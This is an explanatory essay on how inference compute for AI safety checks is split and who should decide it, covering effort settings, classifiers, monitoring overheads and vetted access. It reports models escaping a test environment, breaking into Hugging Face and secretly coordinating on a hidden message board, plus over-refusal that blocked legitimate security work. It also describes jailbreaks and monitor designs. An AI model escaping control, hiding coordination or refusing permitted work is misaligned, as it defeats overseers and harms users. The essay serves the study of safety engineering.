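# Who should set how much inference compute an AI model spends on safety checks

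## What is being divided, and who could divide it

Inference compute is the computing power used to run a trained AI model on requests, as distinct from the computing power used to train it. Some of it goes into the work the user asked for, and some goes into checking whether the request, the answer or an action along the way is safe. Both cost money and can keep the user waiting, so somebody has to decide how much each one gets. The decision could fall to the company that trains and serves the model (the provider), the person or business that sends the requests (the user), or a regulator, or it could follow a rule that ties spending to the stakes of each action.

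### Tokens, reasoning and effort

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments about the length of a short word. It produces its output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model, so longer outputs use more compute. An ordinary chat model starts answering at once, while a reasoning model writes out its working first, without being prompted. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as the standard examples, and notes that such models differ from earlier chat models in their training but hardly at all in their structure.

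The model's working consists of reasoning tokens, and OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them per request. Developers who use OpenAI's API cannot read these tokens but pay for them as output. In an example from a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer are billed as about 3,300 output tokens. About 91% of that bill is for text the user never sees, including any reasoning the model did about safety.

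Users can influence the amount of inference compute through an effort setting. OpenAI's levels are none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max, though not every model offers all of them. Anthropic's *Effort*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, lists five levels, from low to max. Unless the developer picks another level, most Claude models run at high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 run at medium.

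Anthropic describes the effort setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort, a Claude model still thinks about a hard enough problem, but it thinks less. The setting affects everything the model writes, including its calls to tools such as a search engine or a payment system. It does not separate task work from safety work, so a user who lowers effort to save money may reduce both, in proportions that nobody chose. Anthropic warns that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to "skip a check" at low effort in long agent prompts (an agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps). This warning covers checks of any sort, not safety checks specifically.

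Providers do not let developers choose from the full range of reasoning effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that set effort to none, and Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error if a developer tries to switch thinking off. These minimums apply to reasoning in general and reserve none of it for safety. Developers can also set a hard cap on output tokens. If the model hits the cap while it is still reasoning, the user pays for the reasoning and gets no answer.

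### Three kinds of safety spending

Safety deliberation is the part of a model's reasoning about whether a request or action is safe or allowed. The best-known way to produce it is deliberative alignment, which OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes as teaching a model the text of safety policies and training it to reason about them before it answers. Earlier methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, used the policies only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from those examples.

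The training has four steps. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then shows a model the policy text that applies to each prompt and keeps the reasoning and answers that a scoring model with access to the policies rates well, so no human has to write the sample answers. Next it deletes the policy text from these examples and trains on the rest, so that the model has to learn both the contents of the policy and how to apply them. Finally, it runs a round of reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model to supply rewards.

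OpenAI prints an extract of the resulting reasoning from o1. A user had sent a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places, with an instruction not to print the decoded message. The request was for an untraceable payment method for a pornographic website, so that the police could not find the sender. The model decoded the message, consulted the policy on helping people break the law, concluded that the user had chosen the cipher to get around that policy, and refused. Most of that reasoning is plainly safety deliberation. The decoding is harder to classify, because the model needed it whether it was going to help or refuse.

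An external check is a separate classifier or model that inspects requests, answers or actions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) puts one classifier on the text going into a Claude model and another on the text coming out. The output classifier scores the answer token by token and can cut it off partway through. The compute spent on such checks can vary by request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), a light classifier reads every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to a second classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. The light classifier still accounts for about 77% of the compute spent on checking, because it reads about ten times as many exchanges at roughly a third of the compute each.

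OpenAI uses both kinds. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) distinguishes the deliberation OpenAI trains into its main models from Safety Reasoner, a separate reasoning model that reads a policy and judges content against it. Small, fast classifiers select the content Safety Reasoner should check. In some cases it runs asynchronously, so the check uses compute but hardly delays the user's answer. External checks can also read a model's reasoning. The monitoring described in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which review the model's tool actions and whatever reasoning is available.

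An agent may also choose to run safety checks before it acts. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a method developed at Microsoft Research for training agents to do this. At each step the agent writes a plan. It may then open a marked block of safety reasoning, where it considers matters such as harmful intent, changes to permissions and whether the action could be undone. After that it calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. The model opens the block by writing a token, so no separate component decides whether the check runs.

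So the training settles how often the agent checks, and in MOSAIC the relevant terms are visible. For each task the model makes four attempts, and another language model compares every pair and picks the one that is safer and more appropriate. That earns each attempt between 0 and 3 points. A separate term rewards correct formatting, and a length penalty takes points away:

penalty = max(0, (L − 400) / 400), where L is the number of tokens in a turn.

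A turn of 600 tokens loses half a point, whether the 200 tokens over the 400-token threshold went to safety or to the plan. A safety check that pushes a turn over the threshold therefore has to raise the judge's score enough to offset the penalty. Whoever sets the threshold influences how compute is split between safety and planning before any user chooses an effort setting.

External and optional checks can overlap. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) gives an agent a tool, CheckGuard, to call before a high-impact action. The agent is instructed to call it only after the action has passed a basic test of authorisation and feasibility. The agent decides when to call the tool, but a guard outside the agent's own reasoning does the checking.

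### Overhead and share

Let S be the compute spent on safety and T the compute spent on the task. There are two natural ways to express the split. Safety overhead compares safety with the task:

o = S / T

Safety share compares safety with everything:

s = S / (S + T) = o / (1 + o)

Dividing the top and bottom of S / (S + T) by T gives the last form, and solving that for o gives o = s / (1 − s). An overhead, unlike a share, can exceed 100%. At an overhead of 100%, safety takes half of all compute. The two measures are almost equal for very small amounts, but they differ by more than three percentage points at an overhead of 20%, which is about where the published figures lie.

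Those figures have different denominators. OpenAI's figure of roughly 20% for monitoring is an overhead on the compute being monitored, and the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues report for their classifiers is an overhead on running the guarded model. OpenAI has also said that safety reasoning took up to 16% of "total compute" in some launches, which appears to be a share of the total. Agarwal and colleagues also report a share: safety reasoning made up about 20% of the tokens one of their trained models wrote.

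| Published figure | Divided by | Overhead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20%, monitoring (OpenAI) | compute being monitored | 20% | 16.7% |
| 23.7%, classifiers (Sharma and colleagues) | cost of the guarded model | 23.7% | 19.2% |
| Up to 16%, safety reasoning (OpenAI) | total compute | 19.0% | 16% |
| About 20%, optional checks (Agarwal and colleagues) | all tokens the model writes | 25% | 20% |

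On a common scale, OpenAI's figures for monitoring and for Safety Reasoner at its peak are nearly the same, although monitoring appears to use a quarter more compute when the published figures are compared directly. The two figures of 20% are not equal on that common scale.

Even after the denominators are converted, the numbers are not fully comparable because their units differ. Sharma and colleagues applied Anthropic's per-token prices to 1,000 real exchanges that averaged about 19,300 tokens in and 600 out. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, and the classifiers process almost only input, so the same classifiers would show a lower overhead on traffic with short prompts and long answers. OpenAI does not specify what "total compute" includes, and the conversion in the table assumes that it includes the safety reasoning. Some headline numbers are not overheads. The fortyfold saving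 that Cunningham and colleagues report compares their final system with an earlier classifier of their own, so it is a ratio of two values of S and does not involve T.

### Compute spent and performance lost

People also use "the cost of safety" to mean the loss in task performance that follows from making a model safer, which involves no checking at run time. This is the narrower sense of "safety tax". LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, uses "safety tax" and "alignment tax" more broadly, to cover extra developer time, extra compute and decreased performance.

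That loss can come entirely from training. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse more requests and finds that it has also become worse at mathematics. The tax exists even if the model uses no extra compute on safety when it runs, so that S is zero. An external classifier can instead add compute to every request without affecting the model's mathematics, though it may also block some harmless requests, a separate drawback called over-refusal.

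People confuse the two partly because a loss of performance can be restated as compute. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposes defining the tax as the percentage of extra inference compute a safer model needs to get back to its old score. If the model has to be run twice on every task, keeping the better answer, the tax is 100%. If it has to be run four times on a tenth of all tasks, Leike puts the tax at 40%, although counting only the extra runs, as in the first case, gives 30%.

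A tax in this form looks like a safety overhead but behaves differently. The extra runs are task compute, so they raise T and leave S unchanged. If a company doubled its task compute to make up for lost performance, its safety overhead would fall by half even though it did the same amount of checking.

### Ways to fix the split

In the simplest arrangement, the provider sets the default. It trains the model, chooses the starting effort level, runs the external checks and revises all of these when it sees fit. The large providers favour this arrangement in practice. OpenAI, for example, often launches a model under stricter policies, with relatively large amounts of compute for Safety Reasoner where needed, and adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are.

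Customers could choose how much safety checking to pay for, as effort settings already let them do for reasoning as a whole. OpenAI favours a similar arrangement for businesses that run its open safety models, in which the developer picks the policy and decides what, if anything, to do with the verdicts. Vinay Rao of ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on that release, argues that organisations should be free to study, modify and use such tools.

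A legal floor is a minimum amount of compute for safety checks that nobody downstream may go below. It appeals to people who expect competition to push that amount down. Leike supports this expectation, arguing that companies in a highly competitive market cannot afford a significant alignment tax unless someone enforces universal standards, but does not propose a minimum amount of compute.

A required result sets how safe the system has to be, but not how much compute to spend on making it safe. Its supporters care about the harm that remains, not the compute used to reduce it. OpenAI set itself a requirement of this kind in its *Preparedness Framework*, which commits it not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

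A rule that varies with risk requires more checking for actions that could do lasting damage. Its main advocates are researchers who build agents. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system, JevAct, that checks an agent's proposed step only if the step would change something, such as a booking or a setting, or hand the task to someone else. In *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), a separate reviewer decides whether to run each tool call, refuse it or ask a human. The calls it refers to a human include irreversible actions with a large effect.

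Several of these arrangements can operate at once. A user's dial can have a floor, and a provider can follow its own risk rule while answering to a regulator for the result. The arrangements differ in what someone must be able to measure. A default or a dial can work without anyone knowing S. A floor requires a count of S, and also of T if the law states the floor as an overhead or a share. A required result needs a measure of the harm that gets through, and a risk rule needs a way to tell how much damage an agent's action could do before the agent takes it.

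## The case for leaving the split to the provider

The large providers make their case mostly in passing, in papers and posts about how their safeguards work. It starts with the fact that a provider sees the requests of every business that builds on its models, while each business sees only those of its own customers. The provider can therefore notice when the same trick for getting past its safeguards turns up in many accounts at once. After a public trial of its classifiers in February 2025, Anthropic explained that in normal service it could look for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, investigate them, and update the classifiers if those users had found a weakness.

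Providers can also act quickly on what they see. Anthropic generates the training examples for its classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Sharma and colleagues point out that the company can respond to a new threat by changing the list and generating more examples. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner applies a policy that OpenAI can revise faster than it could retrain a classifier.

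This speed makes it sensible to start strict. On launch day nobody knows how people will misuse a new model, so a provider can check heavily at first and relax once it has seen real traffic. OpenAI describes its launches this way, and Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* calls the model's safeguards "intentionally broad" and advises against using the model for professional biology research for now. Anthropic updated the biology classifier in August 2026 and says it is working to make the safeguards more precise. A legal minimum could stop a provider from relaxing its checks after a strict start.

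### What OpenAI spends

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total compute. It did not name the launches that reached this peak or give a typical value.

The figure would presumably be higher if Safety Reasoner checked everything. OpenAI concedes that this kind of reasoning takes too much time and compute to apply easily to all the content on a platform. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers therefore pick out the content that falls within the area, and Safety Reasoner checks only that. The classifiers have high recall, meaning that they miss very little, but they also pick out a good deal of harmless material. Safety Reasoner then sorts the model's outputs into detailed categories, which determine how the system responds. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner runs in steps as the output is generated, so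 it can block an unsafe image or video in real time.

OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. In an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if it was right under several policies at once, Safety Reasoner beat gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model. So did gpt-oss-safeguard, the much smaller open version that OpenAI offers to developers. But OpenAI has found that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. So spending more compute on each message does not reliably produce better judgments, and a provider that has tested both methods is well placed to choose between them.

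OpenAI's other published figure is for monitoring a different danger, misbehaviour by its own models inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 18, OpenAI announced wider monitoring. It estimates that this system adds an overhead of roughly 20% to the monitored compute, though the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

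The new monitoring covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For Astra, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI added the Astra requirement after concluding on August 7 that the model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyber risk in its Preparedness Framework. Until then, OpenAI had focused on the workloads it considered most dangerous, mainly internal use of its frontier models and the training runs for them.

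How much of OpenAI's whole budget this takes depends on a number that the company did not give. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI left the monitored share of its total compute undisclosed. Let m be that share, leaving aside the compute that the monitors themselves use. The overhead on everything OpenAI runs is then

0.2 × m

If OpenAI monitors a tenth of its compute, monitoring adds 2% to the total. If it monitors half, monitoring adds 10%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* equates the 20% overhead with "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster". That is too high, because even in a cluster that runs only monitored work, the monitors would use a sixth of the compute (0.2 / 1.2).

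*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, appears to be the more detailed post that OpenAI promised. It describes four layers of automated checks, followed by a human response. It also covers OpenAI's audits of its internal traffic and its tests of the monitors on recorded incidents.

Figures like these might miss some of the compute that providers use for safety. *Monitoring monitorability*, an OpenAI study of how well a monitor can judge a model's behaviour, found that models are generally easier to monitor when they write out longer reasoning. A provider could therefore replace a model that runs at low effort with a smaller model that reasons for longer and does the job equally well. The switch would make monitoring easier but increase total inference compute. An accountant would probably count the whole increase as task compute, even though the provider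 made the switch for safety.

### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

The best evidence that providers can reduce the compute needed for safety checks comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, because Anthropic has published how much compute they used at each stage of their development. The classifiers are meant to stop people from getting a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic tests them mainly against universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on most or all of a set of forbidden questions.

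According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours testing an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of compute. The version Anthropic announced in February 2025 had a compute overhead of 23.7% and cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

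The 2025 version checked requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that is apparent only when they are read together. Cunningham and colleagues next replaced the two classifiers with one that processes each answer alongside the request. Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to process the answers.

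Cunningham and colleagues then moved to the two-stage system, in which a light classifier selects what an expensive one reads. Its cost is

a + f·b

where a is the cost of running the first stage on all traffic, b is what the second stage would cost if it read all traffic, and f is the fraction of traffic that the first stage passes on.

Cunningham and colleagues express every cost relative to the old pair of classifiers, which they set at 100. On this scale the single classifier costs 150 and the two-stage system 27.8. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the 27.8, so a is about 21.4. The remaining 6.4 pays for the second stage to read about 10% of traffic, so b is about 64:

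21.4 + 0.10 × 64 = 27.8

The first stage uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, so running both stages takes less compute than running the second alone, as long as the first passes on less than two-thirds of exchanges. In this system, it passes on 10%.

Escalation does not deserve all the credit for the fall from 150 to 27.8. The two-stage system also used newer models and a more efficient pipeline, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the updated second-stage classifier was on its own three times cheaper than the classifier it replaced. The whole saving was a factor of 5.4, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the second change, adding a first stage. (A threefold saving would put b at 50, not 64, so the published figures must be rounded.)

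The first stage still read everything and used most of the remaining compute. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe. The guarded model computes internal values for each token as it writes, and the probe multiplies these values by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks. The model has to compute these values anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

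So a falls to practically zero. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which gives

0 + 0.055 × 64 = 3.5

and 3.5 is the relative cost that Cunningham and colleagues report. For the exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score with the classifier's. This works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Relative compute cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
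|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The fall from 150 to 3.5 is the fortyfold reduction that Anthropic advertises, but the reduction from the original pair of classifiers is about 29-fold. In absolute terms, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. This fits the earlier figures, since 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher on a model that uses less compute, because the second-stage classifier would still use the same amount.

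In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the final system refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. That comparison is generous, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original pair refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop a little under a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

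The security results are encouraging, but they rest on few events. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the original pair. At the old rate, testers would have found between three and four in 198,000 attempts, so luck could explain part of the improvement. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. The bounty programme also found none for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the programme did.

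Even with these reservations, the history weakens the case for fixing the amount of compute by law. If a legislature had made the 23.7% overhead of 2025 a minimum, Anthropic would have to use more than twenty times as much compute on safety checks as its newer system needs, even though the newer system is probably safer.

The saving may not carry over to other risks. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a research digest on LessWrong, notes that Google DeepMind developed much the same method, in which probes that use little compute run first and escalation follows. DeepMind applied it to requests for help with hacking, and known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method it tried. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models also starts with low-compute detectors, yet its overhead is about 20%. In the formula, f·b must be much larger there,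 either because the detectors pass on more activity or because the investigators that examine it use a lot of compute. OpenAI's August post gives neither f nor b.

### Who pays for the checks

Users already pay for safety deliberation, because providers charge for reasoning tokens, but external checks are usually not billed separately. The Next Web reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told The Register the company would not pass the cost of its new monitoring on to customers, because the cost comes from internal research. eWeek expects the overhead to reduce margins, though, and The Next Web points out that OpenAI is taking on the expense while preparing to go public, with no profit expected before 2030.

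A good argument for making the provider pay for its own safety checks is that it then has a reason to make them cheaper. Anthropic's work on probes is the kind of result one would hope for. But the provider also saves money by checking less.

Anthropic has moved part of the cost to users by charging for some blocked requests. In 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* said that developers would pay for whatever the model had written before a classifier stopped it. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* said that a refusal would be free if it arrived before the model had written anything, and would not count against the customer's rate limit (a cap on how much a customer can send in a given time). Since September 2026, Anthropic has charged for some of these early refusals and counted all of them against the limit.

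When a classifier blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges the user for the input tokens at the model's normal rate if the request was blocked for biology, the development of competing AI models, or attempts to make the model reproduce its internal reasoning. It does not charge for such refusals over cybersecurity or other harms. Users who then get their answer from a second Claude model pay for that answer as well.

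Anthropic says it charges for blocked requests to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Someone who sends thousands of variations on a forbidden biology question now has to pay for each one. To protect honest users, Anthropic charges only in categories where it measures few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier blocks by mistake).

This is a reasonable way to deter attackers, but it has two weaknesses. The first concerns biology. Anthropic tells users that the Fable classifiers catch a large fraction of the biology questions it considers dual-use, meaning the answers could serve medicine as well as weapons. Many people who ask such questions must be doing ordinary research. Anthropic can easily achieve a low false positive rate if it counts those blocks as correct, and it publishes no rates alongside the billing rule.

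The other weakness is that two of the three categories serve Anthropic's business at least as much as public safety. One stops users from building rival models. The other hinders distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's outputs. A provider that sets how much compute goes to safety checks also decides what counts as safety, and it may use some of that compute to protect its market position.

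### Providers as their own examiners

The few cost figures available all come from the companies that spent the money. OpenAI has published a peak from 2025 and a rough estimate from 2026, but they cover different activities, and outsiders cannot work out from either what the company spends on safety overall. Anthropic's 1% figure covers one family of risks and a model it has since replaced.

A provider that can see all its traffic may still fail to monitor the right part of it. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI staff revealed that the models had been working together for months and leaving one another notes on a message board that no employee knew about (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI says that it had always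 monitored its highest-risk workloads, but it had chosen which workloads those were, and it extended the monitoring only after the break-in. Experts who spoke to *Fortune* estimated that the compute for investigating the incident alone cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Providers can also change their decisions at any time. Anthropic warns developers that the list of billed categories may change again, and OpenAI is not obliged to keep its monitoring at 20%. In August 2026, OpenAI halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its monitoring and security. Anthropic, citing a 186-page risk report, argued that its safeguards were good enough for it to continue, according to The Next Web. Each company may have been right about its own models, but nobody else has the authority to check when the decision is left to the provider.

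Providers can answer that discretion lets them raise safety spending as well as cut it. OpenAI greatly increased its safety spending in August, within weeks of the incident, and a legislature would have struggled to act as fast. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold, and it says that meeting its new security standards came at great cost and delayed its research.

Providers can answer the charge that they grade their own work by pointing to the outsiders they have allowed to test their systems. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI have attacked various versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe three weeks of work inside OpenAI, where they estimated how much of its agents' inference the company was monitoring and found new vulnerabilities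 in the monitoring system. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and its models' alignment.

This arrangement improves on self-assessment, but the provider still decides how far it goes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He also argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give such assessors the same access as employees. An assessor who finds too little monitoring also cannot order more. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought that OpenAI's effort in August looked genuine, but he expected that whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how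 hard it is to verify alignment.

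## The case for letting users set it

A provider sees patterns across all its customers but knows little about any one of them. A request to explain how a piece of malware works may come from a criminal, or from someone whose company that malware has just hit, and often only the sender knows which. Users also bear much of the burden of checking, since they pay for reasoning tokens, wait while the model reasons, and have to get the work done some other way when it wrongly refuses. They also differ in how much risk they can accept. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers using Gemini models, gives the example of video game dialogue, where a developer may accept content that a filter rates as dangerous.

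### The complaint from security teams

Security teams make this case most strongly, because their requests look like an attacker's. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post for Cisco's security research group Talos, is named for the friction caused when safeguards meant for the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. If a model refuses to unscramble malicious code or explain a working exploit, the analyst has to do the job by hand, and during a live attack the lost time helps the attacker.

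Bianco's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face. The company's usual cloud model refused a forensic request during the investigation, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). The switch delayed its response. Hugging Face's business includes hosting such models, and Bianco doubts that most organisations could have switched during a crisis. Bianco proposes "operational sovereignty", in which the organisation has the final say over what its AI may do. A security team would track how often its model refuses, and would either keep a fallback ready or use a model that does not refuse at all.

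People outside security teams have run into the same safeguards. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, about new options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at moments such as when a programmer records a change. Claude Code returned an error about Anthropic's usage policy. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in their own product. It found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer finished the job with GLM 5.3.

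Such complaints seem to have had some basis, judging by Anthropic's own figures. The August update cut the model's biology blocks by about 85%, to reduce false positives, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Then in November, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), early testing of Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, more than half of what Fable 5.1 blocked did not need blocking. But Anthropic found and removed those blocks itself, without giving users a setting to adjust.

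These complaints are about refusals, which can be reduced without cutting compute. Anthropic's single classifier used more compute than the pair it replaced but refused fewer requests. A security team might benefit from more compute spent checking its requests, if the extra compute went toward distinguishing defenders from attackers.

### What users can set today

The effort setting changes the compute used for safety checks only as a side effect, and it gives users less control than its name suggests. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude decides for each request whether to think, and that no effort level guarantees it will. Claude also tends to think less as a conversation gets longer. Developers can reduce thinking further with an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating", although Claude Haiku 5.5 does not reliably follow it. So even where a developer cannot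 switch thinking off, a sentence in the prompt may reduce it, along with any safety deliberation it would have included.

For agents, lower effort saves money but can also leave a person or monitor less to inspect before the agent acts. In guidance for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic noted that lower effort tends to produce fewer tool calls and make Claude act without first explaining its plan.

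OpenAI's newer models have a second control, a "pro" mode that does more work on each request at the same price per token. Developers can combine it with any effort level the model supports. Like the effort setting, it increases the model's work in general rather than on safety checks in particular. Both companies tell developers how many reasoning tokens a response used, but neither separates the tokens used for safety from those used for the task.

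Gemini's filters are closer to a safety control. Developers can adjust five of them, for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content and jailbreaks. Each can be turned off or set to block content with a high, medium or low probability of being unsafe. Google warns that the filters block by probability, not severity, so content that is unlikely to be unsafe can pass even if the harm would be serious. Google also keeps some protections, such as those for child safety, that nobody can adjust.

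These settings change what Gemini blocks, but their effect on compute is less clear. Moving a filter from "block few" to "block most" presumably changes only the cut-off Google applies to a score it has already computed. Turning a filter on may add a check, though Google does not say whether it computes the scores even when the filter is off.

A developer can directly change how much compute goes to safety checks by running gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models that OpenAI released in October 2025. The developer writes the policy, chooses which content to check against it, and sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. Nearly all the compute these models use counts as safety compute, so raising the effort level or checking more content increases S without changing the compute for the task.

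The open models available to users are weaker than Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI keeps for itself, at least on OpenAI's test with several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger open model scored 46.3% on this test and the smaller one 43.6%, against 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. On two simpler tests, the three models scored within about two points of one another.

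OpenAI did not publish how much better the open models classify content at high effort than at low. Its only results by effort level come from general-knowledge questions in 14 languages, where the larger model's average score rose from 78.1 at low effort to 79.9 at medium and 80.9 at high. OpenAI cautions that this test does not directly measure classification. A developer choosing a level therefore has to test all three on their own content to learn how much the extra compute helps.

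No large provider appears to offer a control for safety reasoning that is separate from task reasoning. Adding one to most current models would be hard because they mix the two in a single stretch of text, as o1 did when it decoded the ROT13 message. An agent trained with MOSAIC might be easier to adapt, since it puts its safety reasoning in a marked block, and a setting could in principle change how readily it starts one. For now, the nearest substitute is an external check that the customer runs alongside the provider's model.

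### Looser safeguards for known users

Providers have responded to the complaint about context by asking some users to prove who they are. In November 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. When these safeguards block a request, an older model answers instead (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Claude Opus 5 for biology). Organisations that want Mythos have to apply.

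For security work, users apply through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which also covers Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The program has three tiers, and the tier determines how much it loosens each model's safeguards.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
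| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

Some activities are forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Anthropic warns approved users that the safeguards may still sometimes block permitted work.

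OpenAI has a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described it in April as a shift away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. OpenAI says approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers but are still barred from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests.

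Vetting reduces refusals, but it may not reduce the resources used for safety checks. Anthropic requires most members to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default period. In October, Anthropic said that most customers of Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, could not yet join because Bedrock did not support human review of automated safety flags. Some of the checking therefore happens after the answer instead of before it. Members do not save money either, since Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2.

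The engineer at ./techtipsy objects to nearly every part of this arrangement: the wait, the data retention and the request for a passport or other identity document. Anthropic has since shortened its target response time for the lowest tier to two days. In October, it aimed to answer all applicants within seven business days. The other requirements are harder to drop, because without them Anthropic would have little more than the user's word.

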